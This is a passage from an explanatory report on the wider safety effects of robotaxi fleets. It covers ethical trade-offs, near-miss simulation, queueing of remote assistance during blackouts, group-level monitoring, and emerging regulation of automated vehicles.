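The developers then write down how they will trade one risk against another. Suppose cyclists have a risk of 10 and passengers a risk of 4, and the developers can remove 6 in total. Reducing both risks by the same amount leaves cyclists at 7 and passengers at 1, while making the final risks equal leaves both at 4. The total is 8 either way, so a safety case that reported only the total would not show which option the developers chose.

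Menon and Alexander want evidence that the developers have stated their ethical requirements, that the technical requirements preserve them, and that the vehicle meets them. Someone also has to monitor the vehicle for new behaviour after release. If that behaviour conflicts with the requirements, the developers ask again how people expect the vehicle to behave in that setting.

The method does not determine which trade-off is right or treat a distant harm as better or worse than a near one. A developer could describe the delayed ambulance carefully and still accept the delay. Menon and Alexander propose disclosure, because pedestrians and passengers cannot consent to a trade-off they don't know about. They had not yet tried the method on a real vehicle, so it is unclear how much work it would add or whether developers would disclose embarrassing trade-offs.

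### Near-misses in simulated traffic

A written analysis can identify a blocked street as a hazard but cannot estimate how far the queue will spread. For that, engineers simulate many vehicles on a road network. Simulated drivers seldom crash, because most models make them keep a safe distance, so researchers count near-misses instead. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another, it is

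$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{behind}}-v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

A car 12 metres behind another and 8 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Researchers commonly count anything at or below that as a conflict.

Douglas Gettman and colleagues tested this approach for the US Federal Highway Administration in 2008 by simulating 83 signalised intersections in British Columbia and comparing the simulated conflicts with real crash records. The method is appealing because conflicts are far more frequent than crashes, by about 20,000 to one in this study. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a 10 per cent change takes about 400 events, and 400 conflicts correspond to only 0.02 crashes.

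The simulated conflicts explained 41 per cent of the variation in crashes across intersections. A prediction based on traffic volume alone did better. The simulation also produced too few conflicts between turning and oncoming vehicles, which cause some of the worst crashes. Such a simulation can therefore help compare designs, but it is weak evidence for a claim about the number of injuries.

Navreet Virdi and colleagues (2019) used the same counting software to study connected automated cars among human drivers at four types of junction. With one car in five automated, conflicts fell by 62 per cent at a roundabout but rose by 22 per cent at a signalised intersection. With nine in ten automated, conflicts fell at all four junctions, including a 48 per cent fall at the signalised intersection. A developer who simulated only the final mix of cars would have missed the earlier rise. Engineers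 want this kind of advance warning, but nobody has checked the result against crashes at such junctions, and another car's software might give a different one.

Time to collision also misses some of the harms in this report. An ambulance stuck in stationary traffic isn't approaching anything, so it never counts as a conflict. To reproduce the San Francisco outage, a city-scale model would need unlit traffic signals, a limited number of remote agents, and fire engines on their way to calls, and would have to measure the fire engines' delay. Building such a model would take far less time than driving hundreds of millions of miles, but its results would still depend on how realistically the simulated road users react, which existing tests of simulators measure poorly.

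### Growing a fleet in stages

When simulation is uncertain, an operator can start small and expand only after checking how the service performs. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has begun to use permits in this way. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how a company that needs an exemption from vehicle safety standards also receives an operational authorisation, which limits where and how it can use the cars. NHTSA can widen the limits as the technology improves, or change them when a safety problem appears.

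On 30 July 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox received the first exemption for a commercial passenger vehicle without manual controls. The exemption covers up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*), and Zoox must keep reporting data (Baker Donelson, 2026, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*). A company whose cars already meet the ordinary standards needs no exemption, so these conditions don't limit its growth.

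Small fleets can look better than they are because some effects grow faster than the number of cars. If *N* cars request help at once during a blackout, and 70 agents each take two minutes per request, the total waiting time is as follows.

| Cars asking at once | Wait for the last car (minutes) | Total waiting (car-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 143 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 571 |
| 400 | 11.4 | 2,286 |
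| 800 | 22.9 | 9,143 |

Each time the fleet doubles, total waiting time quadruples. A trial with 100 cars would comfortably pass a five-minute limit, but one with 200 would not. If the company doubled its agents along with its cars, the longest wait would stay the same, so it is more useful to limit the ratio of cars to agents than the number of cars.

Even so, a year of smooth operation doesn't prove that the ratio is right, because there may have been no blackout that year. The operator could test the ratio sooner with a drill, sending its agents several hundred simulated requests within a few minutes and measuring how long the answers take, without stopping a car on the street. It would learn little about jams from the drill, but it would find out about the queue before expanding.

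Holding back a fleet can lead to more injury crashes if its cars are safer than human drivers. If a company of Waymo's size delayed doubling its service by four weeks, it would postpone about 16 million miles of driving. At the injury-crash rates Waymo reports for its cars and for human drivers, the delay would result in about 50 more injury crashes if every robotaxi mile would have replaced a human-driven one, and about 19 more if only half would have. Limiting the number of cars in one neighbourhood would usually result in far fewer additional crashes than limiting the whole fleet.

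RAND researchers made the same argument on a national scale. They estimated that introducing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. Koopman and Widen object that nobody can tell from the first few million miles whether a new system is even slightly safer, and that early road users bear the risk for the benefit of later ones. Their objection is now somewhat weaker for Waymo, which has a long record of injury data, but it still applies to newcomers.

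### Where a car may stop, and who plans for a disaster

The number of waiting cars would matter less if they waited somewhere harmless. Smith has pushed for years for the engineering body SAE to set a minimum standard in its definition of minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 vehicle can reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. A company that wanted to advertise level 4 would then need its cars to do better than stop wherever a doubt arose.

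A floor can also be dangerous, since a rule that always sends the car out of the lane is close to the one that made the Cruise taxi drag a pedestrian towards the kerb. A sensible floor would exclude intersections, railway crossings and fire-station exits as stopping places, but make the car stay still after any collision until a person has checked around it. Even then, a car with failing brakes may do less harm by stopping in an excluded place than by driving on.

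Some events will defeat any such rule. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley want developers and local officials to plan together for a loss of communications, overwhelmed agents and retrieval crews, and streets blocked by the cars themselves. They also want plans for evacuating a city where many people depend on robotaxis. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee, which the government has since disbanded, recommended emergency plans and studies of how well transport would hold up. These plans take staff time on both sides and little else, but there is no record yet of how they perform in a real disaster.

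### Watching each group of road users

A monitoring programme can show a fall in total injuries while one group's injuries rise. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They regard fewer deaths overall as necessary but not sufficient. They also want no identifiable group, such as road workers, wheelchair users or people with darker skin, to be worse off.

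They also warn that the choice of comparison can hide a problem. If every automated car has emergency braking and many older cars do not, the automated fleet could have a better safety record than the average human driver because of its brakes alone, even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Road type also affects the comparison, since the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest.

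Small groups are difficult to monitor because their crashes are rare. A 50 per cent rise above Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes with cyclists would be detectable after about 67 million miles, but a 10 per cent rise would take about 1.7 billion miles, or eight years at Waymo's pace in June 2026. Detecting a rise among cyclists of a particular age or district would take even longer.

Operators could look for earlier signs in data the cars already record. If the distance at which cars pass cyclists typically varies by 40 centimetres, about 130 passes before a software update and 130 after it are enough to detect a change of 10 centimetres. This would let operators detect within days the kind of risk shifting described for the Munich planner. It would miss harm to a cyclist two streets away, and a smaller gap indicates danger, not that anyone was injured.

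### What governments require

The German ethics commission on automated driving published its code in 2017. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, automated driving is justifiable only if it does less harm than human driving. Under the code, designers should also reduce the risk to vulnerable road users and must not program a car to choose which particular people to hit. The code has no legal force, but a 2021 German law made part of it binding by forbidding automated vehicles to weigh human lives by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable.

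An expert group appointed by the European Commission went further in 2020. It recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, even if total harm falls, and that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. These are also only recommendations. The binding EU text is a separate regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, most recently amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

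UN Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, is the international counterpart. It requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, credible test tools and continuous monitoring (UN News, 2026). Regulators will rely on these and on the safety case more than on pass-or-fail vehicle tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation will bind the countries in the underlying agreement that do not opt out (United Nations, 2026). The British government expected it to take effect in early 2027.

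Countries such as the United States, which do not use that approval system, have a parallel technical regulation. According to a Federal Register notice, each signatory is expected to begin its own process to adopt some or all of it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the common standard as requiring systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case.

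Monitoring could expose ripple effects after release if companies have to report them. The draft technical regulation asked manufacturers to investigate "safety-relevant occurrences", report them to the authorities and use what they learned to refine their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But in an April comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop, or require a report when a car completed its safety stop in one. SAE also mentioned conflicts with others during the stop. If the final wording still has this gap, a safety stop that blocks a fire engine could be recorded as a success.

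In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already requires the transport secretary to report on the fleet's performance every year and to take particular account of a statement of safety principles when authorising vehicles. The consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) includes a draft statement of ten principles. One is that automated cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and another covers emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the principles are due to go before Parliament next year, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. Until then they have no statutory force. They would also be weaker than the EU group's recommendation, since a 2 per cent rise in risk for cyclists might not count as disproportionate if everyone else's risk halved.

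The government expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. This leaves out much of what can go wrong between vehicles. A test of one car might well catch a two-minute wait for permission at a dark traffic signal, because no careful driver would do that, but it would be less likely to catch a cruise control that amplifies slowdowns along a line of cars.

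The draft sets no numerical target, because early fleets would produce too little data to test one and crash figures would be available only after the decision to authorise. The government also rejected a standard stricter than careful and competent driving, because it expected this to delay deployment and its safety benefits. One respondent warned that cars held to a higher standard might drive so cautiously that human drivers became more aggressive around them. Under the draft principles, cars should be predictable, but developers are not asked to measure how other people react to them.

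Federal rules in the United States are still mostly unfinished. Companies that receive an exemption must meet its conditions, and a federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA received 517 reports involving automated driving systems from June to the end of 2025. Its follow-up on these and on driver-assistance reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The order does not cover a car that blocks an ambulance if there is no crash.

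The interim guidance on exemptions is only advice, and NHTSA (2026) accepted comments on it until 30 September. In March the agency also began work on binding performance standards. These must use objective tests, which are better suited to measuring braking distance than the time a thousand cars would spend waiting for remote staff. Fischer reports that a new docket will gather material for guidance on remote assistance and emergency crews. The agency's July letter to developers about emergency scenes sets no standard.

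A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would turn the contents of that letter into legal duties. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a closed area within two minutes of an order. Each order could last up to 72 hours. The regulator would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews. The transport secretary has separately asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state rules. Depending on its wording, the programme could weaken state requirements, such as California's 30-second limit, before federal ones replace them.
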